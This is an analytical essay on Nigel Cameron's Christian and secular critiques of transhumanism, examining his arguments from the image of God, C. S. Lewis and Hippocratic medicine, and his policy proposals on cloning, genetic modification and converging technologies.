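# Nigel Cameron's critiques of transhumanism and the posthuman project

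## Who is Nigel Cameron, and what is the transhumanism that Cameron opposes?

Nigel M. de S. Cameron is a British-born bioethicist and writer on technology policy who has worked for many years in the United States. Since the early 2000s Cameron has argued that people should not use technology to become something other than human. Cameron therefore opposes transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to take people beyond present limits of body, mind and lifespan. Cameron's case draws on Christian doctrine and on an old idea of medicine as healing. It also owes much to C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, who warned in 1943 that power over human nature is really power over other people.

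### What transhumanists want

Some transhumanist hopes are close to the aims of ordinary medicine, such as much longer lives in good health and sharper minds, whether through drugs, altered genes or implants. Many transhumanists also want people to merge with machines and become cyborgs, part body and part device. The hope furthest from medicine is "uploading", which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it keeps running after the body has died.

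Uploading depends on a view of the mind that the anthropologist Farman (2022) describes in *Transhumanism*. Transhumanists hold that the mind reduces to brain chemistry, and brain chemistry to information. On this view, a computer could in principle be conscious because it processes information, and the pattern that makes up a particular person could run on silicon instead of nerve cells. Someone who rejects this reduction has no reason to expect the computer to contain a conscious person, and even someone who accepts it can doubt that the copy would be the original person, since the original might still be alive after the copying.

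The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, in an essay about the inner life and "techniques of spiritual development". In 1972 Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who proposed freezing the dead until science could revive them, gave "transhuman" its current technological sense. A movement formed in California in the 1980s, and in 1998 the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association. Cameron began attacking transhumanism only a few years later.

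Transhumanists do not all want the same future. Farman reports a distinction between "carbon-based" transhumanists, who want to improve the living body, and "silicon-based" transhumanists, who look forward to minds in machines. The sociologist James Hughes, a former president of the World Transhumanist Association, is firmly carbon-based. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) defends gradual, democratic human enhancement but opposes creating "completely alien machine minds". An objection to uploading barely affects that position, so it matters which kind of transhumanist Cameron is criticizing.

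### Therapy, enhancement and the posthuman

Much of the dispute depends on a distinction between therapy and enhancement. Therapy restores a function that illness or injury has taken away. Fitting a deaf patient with a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, is therapy. If the patient was deaf from birth, "restores" has to mean something like "brings up towards the human norm". Enhancement gives a healthy person more than normal human function, or a function humans lack. A memory implant that let a healthy office worker recall every document word for word would be enhancement.

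A posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities go so far beyond ours that it may no longer count as human. One example would be an uploaded mind that never aged and thought a thousand times faster than any living person. The worker with the memory implant would not be posthuman, though some transhumanists would see that worker as "transhuman", in transition from human to posthuman.

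Cameron recognizes that the same device can serve as both treatment and enhancement. In their autumn 2010 article *In Search of “Better Humans” and a Brave New World*, Cameron and James expected brain implants to arrive as real medicine, for stroke victims among others, and then to spread to healthy buyers who wanted better memory, new skills or new ways to communicate. Drugs raise the same difficulty. Doctors prescribe Ritalin to children with attention-deficit disorder, and Cameron and James reported a worry that such prescribing was sliding from treatment into social control. They also noted that in 2009 the British Home Office had asked its drugs advisers how to regulate "smart drugs", amid fears about how their use by healthy people would affect an already competitive society.

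### "Human" as second-rate

Cameron defines transhumanism in *The only problem with 'transhumanism' is Jesus*, an article for CARE, a British Christian charity. Cameron wrote it just after recording a radio debate with Micah Redding, the software designer who founded the Christian Transhumanist Association. The article is undated, but Premier Unbelievable, the programme that hosted the debate, advertised an October 2019 event alongside the debate, so both the debate and the article date from in or around 2019.

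Cameron begins the article by noting that a wheelbarrow already lets people do what no unaided human could do. Brain implants are different, Cameron allows, "But not entirely different." Since all technology gives people extra power, Cameron distinguishes transhumanism by its judgement about the worth of being human. In Cameron's account, transhumanists welcome the new technologies as a way to get beyond being human, "Because 'human' is second-rate."

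Cameron considers the most memorable statement of that attitude to be a remark by Kevin Warwick, who taught cybernetics at Reading University in England. Warwick said in the magazine *Wired* in February 2000 that he had been born human, but that this was "an accident of fate", a condition of time and place that "we have the power to change".

Cameron's definition fits some transhumanists very well and others badly. Ettinger, in a 1989 preface that Farman quotes, put mortality and humanity on one side of history and "immortality and transhumanity" on the other. But many transhumanists claim the Enlightenment and humanism as their own inheritance, and present cyborgs as the latest stage in a long history of human tool use. Cameron's wheelbarrow example also concerns tools, but he uses it to argue the opposite. A person can want to stop ageing without thinking human beings second-rate, just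 as a person can want spectacles without despising eyes. Cameron builds this disputed attitude towards human beings into his definition, and one remark by Warwick is weak evidence for ascribing it to a whole movement.

Some fifteen years before the CARE article, Cameron accepted an invitation to address a transhumanist conference at Stanford Law School, and later joked about having been "one of two 'humans' on the programme". Cameron's tone toward transhumanists has varied. In 2010 Cameron and James called them "a network of science-fiction enthusiasts and outlandish thinkers", while in the CARE article Cameron still finds the project crazy but admires people who "ask visionary questions" about the distant future.

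Transhumanists call critics of this kind "bioconservatives," a label used mostly by opponents for writers who want strict limits on technologies that alter human nature. The two best known are Leon Kass, the physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whose *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) is on the reading list at the end of Cameron and James's article. The label suits Cameron only loosely, because he and James ask for a future "both pro-technology and pro-human" and see the stewardship of creation as a duty that requires technology.

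### From medical ethics to technology policy

Cameron came to transhumanism through medicine. After studying at Cambridge and Edinburgh, Cameron founded the journal *Ethics and Medicine* in the early 1980s, according to SourceWatch's *Nigel Cameron*. *The New Medicine: Life and Death after Hippocrates* followed in 1991 and was reissued a decade later (Cameron, 2001). It is about Hippocratic medicine, a healing profession bound by the moral limits of the Hippocratic Oath. Cameron later used this idea of medicine to argue against enhancement, but had developed it by the first edition, seven years before the World Transhumanist Association was founded and before the movement had much of an organisation.

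Cameron joined American evangelical institutions in the 1990s. The fullest record is *Nigel M. de S. Cameron, PhD, MBA*, a biographical note by the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity (CBHD), a Christian research centre that Cameron helped to found. It lists a chair of theology and culture at Trinity Evangelical Divinity School in Illinois and the post of first provost of Trinity International University. Cameron then moved into politics, and Fox News introduced Cameron as dean of the Wilberforce Forum, an evangelical body, and as a witness at congressional hearings on human cloning.

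Cameron then held several posts at once. IVP Academic's author page, *Nigel M. de S. Cameron*, lists Cameron as director of the Council for Biotechnology Policy in Washington, research professor of bioethics at Chicago-Kent College of Law, and president of the Institute on Biotechnology and the Human Future. Charles Colson, the former Nixon aide who became an evangelical leader after prison, chaired the council, and in 2004 he and Cameron co-edited *Human Dignity in the Biotech Century*. ReligionLink's *Nigel Cameron* places the institute at Chicago-Kent, which is part of the Illinois Institute of Technology. Cameron was also founding director of that university's Center on Nanotechnology and Society, which Whova's conference speaker note, *Nigel Cameron*, describes as the first American university centre on nanotechnology and its social effects.

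In 2007 Cameron founded the Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies (C-PET), a Washington think tank, and led it for ten years. Fulbright Canada (2015), announcing a six-month research post for Cameron at the University of Ottawa from March 2016, gives the same founding year and calls the centre non-partisan. In 2010 Cameron was also executive chairman of BioCentre, a London think tank on the ethics of new technologies, where Matt James, the co-author of that year's article, was associate director. According to CBHD, Cameron has also served on American delegations to the United Nations General Assembly and UNESCO, and has testified to both houses of Congress and to the European Parliament.

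Robots and AI became Cameron's main subject only in 2017. From July of that year to September 2018, Cameron wrote for the British website UnHerd, mostly about technology companies and jobs. The 2018 articles include "The existential risks of AI" and "Who wants to live forever?" The academic publisher Polity published Cameron's book *Will Robots Take Your Job?* in 2017, and CARE published *The Robots Are Coming: Us, Them and God* that October.

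### One critic, two kinds of reader

Cameron habitually argues differently for different readers, as the two books show. In the Polity book, Cameron assumes only that economists could be wrong to expect enough new jobs, and asks governments to prepare for that possibility. The CARE book has God in its subtitle and opens with the announcement that the world "will soon be teeming with new creatures" that humans have made.

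The contrast is sharper on transhumanism. The CARE article, written for church readers, rests on the teaching that God made humans in the divine image and then became one of them in Jesus. For legislators, Cameron and others based their calls for public policy on risk and rights, in a 2003 manifesto and 2008 testimony. The 2010 article falls between these approaches. Cameron and James open with Lewis and quote Genesis, but most of their worries need no religious premise. They ask whether companies should be able to patent human embryos, whether insurers and employers will discriminate by genes, and whether enhancement will create a "new feudalism" by concentrating wealth and intelligence in a few people.

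The second, secular way of arguing had a practical purpose. Cameron wanted opponents of abortion to work with people who supported abortion rights but shared their fears about cloning, designer babies and the patenting of genes. CBHD's conference report *Living in the Biotech Century* quotes an early article in which Cameron described that cooperation and listed among the shared concerns the power of nanotechnology and cybernetics "to enhance and thereby demean human dignity". Since the doctrine of the Incarnation was unlikely to persuade such allies, the secular arguments Cameron offered them have to stand without the theology.

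Cameron has written little that deals directly with transhumanism, and most of it is short. The CARE article is little more than a thousand words long. The article with James is four pages long, and about one of them covers enhancement. The other main sources are the manifesto and the testimony, while the longer books are chiefly about medicine, jobs and machines. Their brevity is a weakness of the two articles, since neither works through a transhumanist philosopher's argument. Warwick, who supplies a memorable quotation, is an engineer, and the technologist Bill Joy, whom Cameron and James cite on the end of human nature, was warning about it.

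### Since 2019

Cameron has written little on enhancement since the debate with Redding, and somewhat more on AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated CARE piece from after the UnHerd period, considers whether computers might suddenly become more intelligent than any human. Cameron writes that this may happen soon, in many years, or never, and that because nobody can rule it out "we need to take it very seriously". In *Are the Robots coming for our jobs?*, a chapter for Christian readers, Cameron (2021) returns to employment and does not discuss the merging of people with machines. The chapter contrasts Kodak, which once employed 145,000 people, with Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012. Cameron then asks for a "theology of retirement" to prepare churches for a world with less paid work.

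Cameron then turned to biography. *Dr. Koop* (Cameron, 2025) is a life of C. Everett Koop, Ronald Reagan's surgeon general, and runs to more than 400 pages. Before it was published, Cameron was already planning a life of Ruth Barnhouse, the psychiatrist who treated Sylvia Plath, according to his newsletter *An Update, and Another Project*.

Cameron's latest known statement that touches on enhancement is an address to CBHD's conference on June 27, 2025, "Biotech Promises, and Biotech Perils: A Quarter-Time Report". In it, Cameron repeated the early article's words on enhancement and added a look back at forecasts. Cameron recalled a scientist telling a congressional committee that enough money would cure cancer by 2010. Cancer rates had fallen, but according to CBHD's summary, Cameron attributed this far more to less smoking and earlier detection than to radical new technology, and concluded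 that biotechnology and nanotechnology had not brought the transformation people expected. In 2010, Cameron and James had repeated an official hope of ending death and serious suffering from cancer by 2015, while noting that some thought it too optimistic. No later statement by Cameron on enhancement or AI has come to light from 2025 or 2026.

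## Why does Cameron think it wrong to remake human beings?

Cameron makes two arguments against remaking human beings, one from Christian doctrine and one from C. S. Lewis. His writing on medicine suggests a third, though he doesn't apply it to enhancement himself. All three rule out less than his tone implies.

### The image of God and the Incarnation

In the CARE article, Cameron builds the theological argument from two neighbouring verses of Genesis and the birth of Jesus. It runs roughly like this:

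1. God put humans on earth to run it for him (Genesis 1:28), and technology is part of that job.
2. God made humans in his own image (Genesis 1:27), as much like himself as creatures in space and time could be.
3. God then became a human being in Jesus, which Christians call the Incarnation.
4. No created thing can rank above the kind of creature that God made like himself and then became.
5. So a cyborg or an uploaded mind, whatever its powers, is not "a step up" from a human being.

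Cameron doesn't state the fourth step, which is the one a Christian might dispute. In his letter to the Philippians, Paul describes the Incarnation as an act of humility. That shows God's generosity, but it doesn't obviously show how high humans rank.

Even if we grant the fourth step, the argument shows only that remaking ourselves would not raise our rank. "You can certainly become a cyborg one day, if you like," Cameron writes, and he warns only against thinking of this as a promotion. This is a fair answer to Kevin Warwick, who called being human an accident of fate, but it doesn't answer someone who wants a brain implant because she keeps forgetting names.

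Even if nothing created is higher than a human, it doesn't follow that people may not alter the human body, so Cameron needs another premise. The obvious one is that extending human power is wrong in itself, but he can't use it if wheelbarrows are acceptable. Supporters of enhancement reason in the same way, though they use such comparisons to calm alarm about new technology, whereas Cameron wants to calm excitement. An essay on human enhancement ethics on Nick Bostrom's website describes their habit of asking how the stimulant modafinil differs from a good cup of tea, and whether shoes are a kind of foot enhancement.

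A wheelbarrow leaves the body unchanged, unlike technologies that alter it, and this difference matters to Cameron and Wyatt (2010). Cameron wrote the paper with John Wyatt, a British paediatrician, for a Cape Town congress held by the Lausanne Movement, an international evangelical network. They ask Christians to treat the human body "with special respect", because it is the form in which God became flesh.

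Cameron and Wyatt also argue from the resurrection. Christians believe that Jesus rose from the dead as a physical human being. Cameron and Wyatt see this as "God's vote of confidence in the created human nature", since God affirmed the original design when he could have abandoned it. They conclude that perhaps people are not free to change the body's physical structure "without very careful thought".

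This is a mild conclusion. A person could think very carefully about an implant and then have it fitted.

The resurrection also makes it harder to argue that the body should be left as it is. In the same passage, Cameron and Wyatt call the risen Jesus "the blueprint for a new type of person" and expect God to transform humanity as well as sustain it. Christians have never settled how much newness to expect. According to *Resurrection of the Dead* in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, the tradition has steered between the extremes of a return to the state that humans lost in the fall and something utterly new, beyond even the original paradise. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, helped to limit this newness by insisting, against the Gnostics, that the body itself would rise, which means that the new life has to transform this one rather than be an escape from it.

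Uploading looks very like an escape, but extending a body's life or improving its memory does not. Cameron could object that transforming people is work for God, not scientists. He would then have to explain why doctors may heal bodies but not improve them, when God will one day do both.

### Redding's Christian transhumanism

Micah Redding accepts nearly all of Cameron's premises but still favours transhumanism. The two debated on Premier Unbelievable?, in an episode released on 19 July 2019 (Premier Plus, 2019). According to the programme's summary, Redding argued that Christians should not fear transhumanism and should bring a Christian worldview to shaping technology. Cameron argued that the Incarnation makes no sense apart from human embodiment.

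Redding does not object to embodiment. In *Christianity as Transcendent Humanism*, a talk on the ascension, Redding stresses that the first Christians believed Christ kept his human body in heaven. He starts from Psalm 8, which places humans "a little lower than the angels". The New Testament letter to the Hebrews quotes that psalm and, on Redding's reading, argues that Christ has a greater role than the angels because he is human. This argument defends Cameron's fourth step better than Cameron does, since angels are the one kind of creature a Bible reader might well rank above people. Cameron and Wyatt cite the same psalm, in a translation where each person lacks only "a very little of God", but do not discuss angels.

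Redding also gives a secular version of this argument. He borrows the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a human brain can in principle run any computation, so a superintelligent AI would differ from a human mind only in processing power and storage. If that is right, a posthuman mind would not be a higher kind of mind either.

Cameron and Redding disagree mainly about what the image of God is. Cameron treats it as a standing that every human already has in full, while Redding treats it more as a task. In an interview with the theologian Ted Peters, published in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2023), Redding calls technology "an outgrowth of being made in the image of a Creator". His example is that humans are the only species on the planet able to deflect a killer asteroid. He similarly argues in *The Infinite Resurrection* that the resurrection shows the physical world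 is good and needs transformation, and that early Christians saw it as a continuing process they took part in, for instance by healing the sick.

Much of Cameron's argument therefore doesn't apply to Redding. His Christian Transhumanist Association hopes that technology, together with following Christ, will make people "more human", and Peters points out that its members did not write "posthuman". The association also has no role for "a fleshless future", according to *From San Junipero to Eternity?*, an article in the journal *Zygon*. Cameron has offered no test that would prove that one of Redding's enhanced Christians was no longer human.

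Redding's argument is also incomplete, because a God-given calling to create does not settle what people should create. People who make weapons are creating things too. Redding says that the image of God is "creative and relational" and brings responsibility as well as ability, which is sensible but does not resolve any hard case. Peters, who likes much of Christian transhumanism, complains that transhumanists in general underestimate the human capacity for "destructive evil".

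Cameron has a related difficulty with dignity. He and Wyatt hold that a person's dignity depends on what God created and not on "our function or our biological potential". It follows that extra abilities can neither raise nor lower anyone's dignity, which makes it hard to see how enhancement could "demean human dignity", as Cameron has put it elsewhere. The most charitable reading is that enhancement can insult people's worth without reducing it, as slavery does. Cameron then has to show that remaking people does insult them, and for that he turns to Lewis.

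### Lewis on power over human nature

Redding claims Lewis as an ally, a Christian writer who thought modern people's dreams were too small. Cameron and James value Lewis for *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which they call "prophetic".

Lewis's reasoning begins with ordinary technology. People talk about "Man's power over Nature", but particular people hold this power, and they can sell it to others, withhold it or use it against them. The problem becomes much worse when the power is over human nature, because its holders can then decide what other people will be like. Later generations cannot object before they exist, and once they are born, the designers may already have chosen their tastes and values. Cameron and Wyatt quote Lewis's image of a Roman triumph, in which Man is both the victorious general and the prisoner who follows his chariot.

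As an argument against designing descendants, it comes to this:

1. A technique for changing human nature gives some people power over others.
2. When they use it on people not yet born, those people have no say.
3. To design people for one's own purposes, without their having a say, is to treat them as manufactured things.
4. Nobody should treat people as manufactured things.
5. So nobody should design their descendants in this way.

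Cameron states the conclusion more broadly. In both 2010 papers, he and his co-authors warn that we will turn *ourselves* into "artifacts of our own manufacture". But Lewis objected to some people shaping others, and an adult who chooses an implant for her own head is shaping herself. Cameron and Wyatt have a separate argument that applies to her. They say the human body was long "the last frontier of the natural order", the one thing people had to accept as given. But they do not explain why it would wrong anyone for her to cross that frontier alone and by choice.

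The argument is much stronger in the cases Cameron mostly uses it for, where the people affected have no say. One is commodification, or turning people into goods. Cameron and James cite the American biotechnology industry's trade group, which argued that companies could properly patent genetically engineered human embryos. Patents are for inventions, so this is an especially clear example of treating an embryo, which Cameron regards as a human being, as a manufactured thing.

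The other case is eugenics, the attempt to breed better people. Cameron and James describe pressure to let parents use IVF to choose a baby's sex for purely social reasons. They ask where the choosing would stop once genetic changes become possible, and whether it would extend to eye colour, baldness or temperament. Cameron and Wyatt contrast this with German law, which they described in 2010 as allowing doctors to offer IVF but requiring them to implant embryos "without quality control".

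Cameron and Wyatt also apply Lewis's argument to people already alive. If scientists come to see violence and religious fanaticism as malfunctions of the brain, somebody will have to decide what counts as a malfunction, and that person will have a good deal of power over everyone else's beliefs.

The obvious objection is that parents and schools already shape children without their consent. They choose a child's language, diet, religion and often friends, and some of the effects last for life. If shaping people without their consent turns them into products, then so does any ordinary upbringing.

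Lewis replies in the same book by distinguishing traditional teachers, who pass on moral standards that bind them as much as their pupils, from "conditioners", who stand outside all such standards and pick the next generation's values. On this reply, the difference depends on whether the people doing the shaping answer to anything beyond their own preferences, not on whether the people being shaped consent.

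This seems right, but it narrows the argument considerably. One couple might alter an embryo so that their child will resist malaria. They are relying on a standard, good health, that the child will almost certainly share. Another couple might choose a placid temperament for their child because they want quiet evenings. Lewis gives us a reason to condemn the second couple but hardly any reason to condemn the first, although both have made a change that their grandchildren may inherit. Permanence does not separate genes from upbringing. A grown child can reject her schooling but not her genome, but she cannot choose a different mother tongue either, and nobody thinks her parents wronged her by speaking to her.

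### The Hippocratic argument

Cameron's view of medicine depends on a story of rise and decline. The rise is easiest to follow in the articles he wrote after *The New Medicine*. In Christianity Today's *Doctors Under Oath* (1995), he credits Hippocrates with binding medical practice to moral commitments. Doctors who swore the Oath made their promises before God, whereas most modern replacements are "simply human statements of intent". In *Why Hippocrates would welcome The Hippocratic Post* (2016), Cameron adds that doctors have to hold one another to account because neither patients nor governments are well placed to judge their work.

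The book is about the decline of the Hippocratic tradition, which, according to the publisher's summary, Cameron connects with society's growing acceptance of euthanasia and assisted suicide. He warns that doctors are "liable to follow any fundamental shift in society's values", and gives the medical crimes of Nazi Germany as an example. According to a bookseller's description, he objects to the "relief of suffering" as medicine's new goal because people have stretched it to include the suffering of relatives, doctors and society.

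Enhancement does not appear in these descriptions or in the articles of 1995 and 2016. Cameron does attack enhancement in the CARE article and the two 2010 papers, but he does not mention Hippocrates there. He has told Congress that therapy and enhancement differ, which fits his idea of medicine as healing, but readers have to infer a rule against enhancement from the Oath themselves. The inference is natural, because in 1995 Cameron asked whether medicine was becoming "just another consumer-wants-satisfaction enterprise", with doctors as technicians who do whatever the customer asks. A healthy person who asks a doctor for a better memory is that sort of customer. The inferred argument would be that doctors exist to heal the sick, that enhancement heals nobody, and that doctors should therefore refuse to provide it.

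Vaccination is a problem for this argument. A healthy child who gets a measles vaccine has no illness to heal, and becomes more resistant to measles than an unvaccinated child normally is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), revised in November 2026, uses vaccines to argue against defining treatment as a return to normal function. Most people regard vaccines as proper medicine, yet on that definition they look like enhancements.

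A defender can widen "healing" to include preventing disease, but it would then cover not only vaccines but also a memory implant that protected healthy people against dementia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that whether a technology is an enhancement depends on how it is used. Ankle surgery is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive edge. The Hippocratic argument could therefore help a doctor choose whom to operate on, but it could not help a government decide which devices to ban.

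The historical evidence is also weak. Oxford University Press (2017) reports little evidence that doctors in antiquity used the Oath much. The first certain reference to it dates from the first century AD, some four centuries after Hippocrates. The classicist Helen King reports in *Hippocrates Now* (2020) that scholars no longer believe that Hippocrates wrote the Oath or that it represented Greek doctors in general. There has never been a time when all doctors swore a version of it, and its use increased only in the last decades of the twentieth century.

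Cameron acknowledges some of this in The Hippocratic Post. He accepts that Hippocrates may not have written the Oath, and follows the historian Ludwig Edelstein in treating its opposition to euthanasia as a minority view that later became mainstream. Doubts about authorship therefore do little to weaken his argument. He also cites research by his friend Robert Orr, who found that American medical schools used the Oath more often as the twentieth century went on, while its requirements became less specific.

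Cameron says that the Hippocratic Oath "has long been the basis of consensus medicine", but if most doctors never swore it, it is much less clear what modern doctors have abandoned. The ideal could still be a good one, but Cameron would then have to defend it on its merits. When he does so in 1995, he returns to the theological argument, praising Hippocrates for anticipating the care of "those who are made in the image of God".

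### A memory implant for stroke patients

Cameron's own example of a brain implant that starts as medicine and spreads to healthy buyers best shows what the three arguments rule out. Suppose a company makes a device that helps stroke patients retain new memories. Five years later, it starts selling the device to healthy accountants who want to remember every figure they read.

Nothing in Cameron's argument counts against treating the stroke patient. In his view, God has put humans in charge of creation and given them technology for that task, doctors exist to treat people like this, and the patient is not a product of anyone's design.

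The accountant's case is harder. She may have the implant under the argument from the image of God, so long as she does not imagine that it lifts her above ordinary humans. Under the resurrection argument, Cameron and Wyatt would want her first to consider very carefully whether perfect recall would help her "better fulfill" her humanness. She might decide that it would not, because remembering every insult word for word may make it harder to forgive. But if she decides that it would, their argument gives her no reason to refuse the implant.

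Lewis gives her no reason to refuse either, as long as the choice is hers and she controls the device. He does give her one if her firm makes the implant a condition of employment or the manufacturer can edit what she remembers, because other people then have power over her mind. He also gives her one if a later, genetic version passes to her children. But a law against compulsory implants would stop the employer while still letting the accountant next door buy one.

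On the Hippocratic argument, the surgeon should treat the stroke patient and turn the accountant away, because a wish to be better at accounting, unlike a stroke, cannot justify the risks of brain surgery. Cameron did not make this argument, though it is the only one of the three that would keep a willing adult from getting the device. It would also bind only doctors. If the company brought out a headset that did the same job without surgery, the accountant would not need a surgeon. And if the implant turned out to delay dementia, a surgeon who approves of vaccines would struggle to say why she could not have it.

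## What did Cameron want governments to do about converging technologies?

Only governments can make rules for everyone, and Cameron spent much of the 2000s asking them to act. He and his allies made four specific demands on genetics, but he asked for very little on brain implants and nanotechnology, even though he found their dangers more sobering.

### The 2003 manifesto

On 5 February 2003 the Council for Biotechnology Policy, which Cameron directed, released a three-page manifesto called "The Sanctity of Life in a Brave New World". Religion News Service (2003) reported that more than 25 religious and scientific leaders had signed it, and that Cameron worried most about plans to clone human embryos for experiments and recent advances of the Human Genome Project.

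The signatories came from most parts of the American religious right, along with a few conservatives better known for other things. They included James Dobson of Focus on the Family, the Southern Baptist Albert Mohler, the head of the Catholic Knights of Columbus, the former judge Robert Bork, the magazine editor Bill Kristol, the neurosurgeon Ben Carson and C. Everett Koop, whose biography Cameron later wrote.

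In the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *A Manifesto on Biotechnology and Human Dignity*, the signatories borrow Lewis's warning about power over later generations. They demand bans on all human cloning and on inheritable genetic modification (changes to sperm, eggs or embryos that pass to descendants), a law against genetic discrimination, and a wide review of patents on human genes, cells and tissue.

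Congress never passed the cloning ban, although hardly any of its members wanted cloned babies. The House of Representatives voted for a ban within weeks, but the Senate did not, because its members disagreed about research. Several senators had just introduced a rival bill that combined a cloning ban with protection for stem-cell research. The Christian Legal Society and the Catholic bishops' pro-life office objected to the bill's support for research on embryonic stem cells. The manifesto's signatories also rejected cloning for research, which they saw as "creating, killing, and harvesting one human being" for the sake of others.

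The signatories got most of what they wanted on inheritable modification, though much later and in an unusual form. In December 2015 Congress added a condition to the Food and Drug Administration's budget that forbids the agency from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a deliberately modified embryo. No such trial can lawfully go ahead without the agency's review, so the condition works as a ban on clinical use. But it lapses unless Congress renews it with each budget, and it leaves private laboratories free to edit embryos they do not intend to implant.

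Congress passed the law against genetic discrimination in May 2008, by 95 votes to none in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House. It covers health insurance and employment but not life, disability or long-term-care insurance. In 2010 Cameron and Wyatt were still asking governments to outlaw genetic discrimination "comprehensively".

Congress held no general review of patents, but it barred patents on human organisms, first in a 2004 spending law and permanently in 2011. The ban covered the embryo patents that had alarmed Cameron. In 2013 the Supreme Court decided that nobody can patent a human gene merely by isolating it, although synthetic DNA copied from a gene can qualify. The justices reasoned that a natural gene is not an invention and did not invoke the signatories' argument from human dignity.

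The manifesto probably contributed little to this. Members of Congress had been introducing bills on genetic discrimination since the mid-1990s, and the 2015 condition followed new alarm about gene editing.

The manifesto also covers only part of what Cameron came to worry about. It contains nothing about transhumanism, brain implants or intelligent machines, although James Hughes attacked it from the transhumanist side. Colson and Cameron (2004) reprinted it as an appendix to *Human Dignity in the Biotech Century* and added a chapter on those subjects by the physician Christopher Hook.

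### One interconnected "brain"

*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002) disturbed Cameron more than any other official document. It came out of a December 2001 workshop held by the Department of Commerce and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research. Its editors both worked at the NSF. Mihail Roco was an engineer in charge of nanotechnology programmes, and William Sims Bainbridge was a sociologist.

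The four technologies were nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). Nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, was supposed to bring the others together. Nerve cells and computer chips both consist of molecules, so an engineer who could work at that scale might join them. One modest application would be an artificial sensor wired to a nerve cell to restore sight in some kinds of blindness.

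Roco and Bainbridge hoped for much more. They expected fast connections between brains and machines within ten to twenty years, which would change factory work, control cars and "ensure military superiority". They thought there might be world peace by the end of the century, and that humanity might become "like a single, distributed and interconnected 'brain'".

In *Knowledge politics and new converging technologies*, Fuller (2009) surveyed how academic publications used the phrase "converging technologies" and found that it mostly referred to business information systems and teaching methods before 2002, and usually to the NSF's project afterwards.

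### The 2008 testimony

On 19 June 2008 Cameron testified before a House subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade, which wanted to know whether human modification might start "a new kind of arms race". In his written testimony, in *Genetics and other Human Modification Technologies*, he told the members that transhumanism had "plainly" influenced the NSF report.

Cameron does not say how he knows this, but there is some evidence for it. The report's contributors discussed uploading, and Hughes wrote a chapter for a later volume from the same series of workshops. Bainbridge has also written of a new scientific creed that would replace religion. But according to Fuller, Roco contrasted his own "fast but focused" programme with the "science fictional" approach of Eric Drexler and Ray Kurzweil, two of the futurists whom transhumanists most admire. Fuller also suggests a more practical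 motive for the whole enterprise, since physics and chemistry were losing students and jobs after the Cold War and needed a new purpose. The charge seems fair to Bainbridge but doubtful for Roco. Cameron has a better point when he says that, whatever the source of these ideas, senior officials were now treating them as realistic and welcome.

Cameron feared that countries might compete to re-engineer brains and link them to machines, which could destabilise relations between them and produce "a super-race", ending the ideals on which democracy depends. He does not explain what would drive this competition, but presumably, as in other arms races, each country might prefer that nobody enhance soldiers or scientists, yet fear being the only one to hold back.

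This argument could backfire with legislators, because someone who believes in the race may decide that the United States should win it. Roco and Bainbridge were already presenting military superiority as a benefit of converging technologies. A national ban like those in the manifesto would not help, since rival countries could ignore it. Cameron needed an international agreement with a way to check that members complied. He offers the UNESCO declaration on bioethics as a precedent and observes that nobody had yet settled where global governance should happen.

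Cameron then announces six sets of policy questions but numbers only five. (The sixth may be the passage on "human augmentation", which has its own heading.) On hazard, he argues that even if accidents with nanotechnology are unlikely, one serious misjudgement could do enormous damage. On privacy, he expects tracking chips and face recognition to make it "a costly commodity", a worry that now looks well founded. On equity, he predicts a "nano-divide", because access to new treatments will probably depend on existing wealth. He considers the question of the human condition the most important and the hardest to define.

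The testimony has only one line on military use, to the effect that it raises special issues. This is strange for testimony to a subcommittee on nonproliferation. C. Ben Mitchell, a bioethicist and ally of Cameron's, had already proposed a usable rule. In an interview with Tennant in *Define ‘Better’* (2004), Mitchell said he would accept an enhancement for a soldier who volunteered and understood the consequences, provided that it was reversible and could not pass to children.

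Cameron tries to say where treatment ends. He admits that the line is "not easily drawn" but calls the principle clear. He puts restoring a human function in a different category from adding a function that humans lack or raising one to a level "not found in humans".

Cameron's two categories leave out enhancements that raise a person's ability to a level he never had but other humans do. For example, an implant could give a man of average memory the memory of the best chess player alive. It would not restore anything he had lost, but his new memory would still be within the human range. Many of the enhancements people might buy would be of this kind.

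Cameron says that the new technologies "undoubtedly require global assessment" and that the implications of enhancement "remain to be addressed", but he proposes no law, ban, treaty or agency. Congress had already gone further in one respect. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, a sceptical 2007 survey in The New Atlantis, quotes a legal requirement that some federal nanotechnology money go to research on social concerns, including nanotechnology's possible use "in enhancing human intelligence".

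Cameron had asked for more two years earlier. In the abstract of *Nanotechnology and the human future*, Cameron (2006) says that funding research on social questions is not enough, and that "respect for the human condition must frame the development of nanotechnology". He argues on commercial grounds that an industry that ignores public unease may lose its market, as when Europeans rejected genetically modified crops as "Frankenfoods". A company could accept this without sharing any of Cameron's beliefs. But the argument depends on what the public dislikes, and if people came to want memory chips, it would favour selling them.

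Cameron also views the federal government more favorably in the 2006 abstract, where he describes its policy as encouraging nanotechnology while "respecting the integrity of the human condition". In 2008 he warns that NSF leaders look forward to changing that condition. Both can be true if supporters of such change did not yet control policy, but then the danger was less advanced than his testimony implies.

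### The European alternative

Cameron recommended a European report to the subcommittee as a "useful counter-weight". The European Commission had set up a group of 25 experts in response to the American one, and the group's rapporteur, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, drafted its findings. *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann 2004) proposes engineering "for" the mind and body instead of "of" them. For example, finding a better way to present information to a doctor is engineering for the mind, while putting a chip in the doctor's brain is engineering of it.

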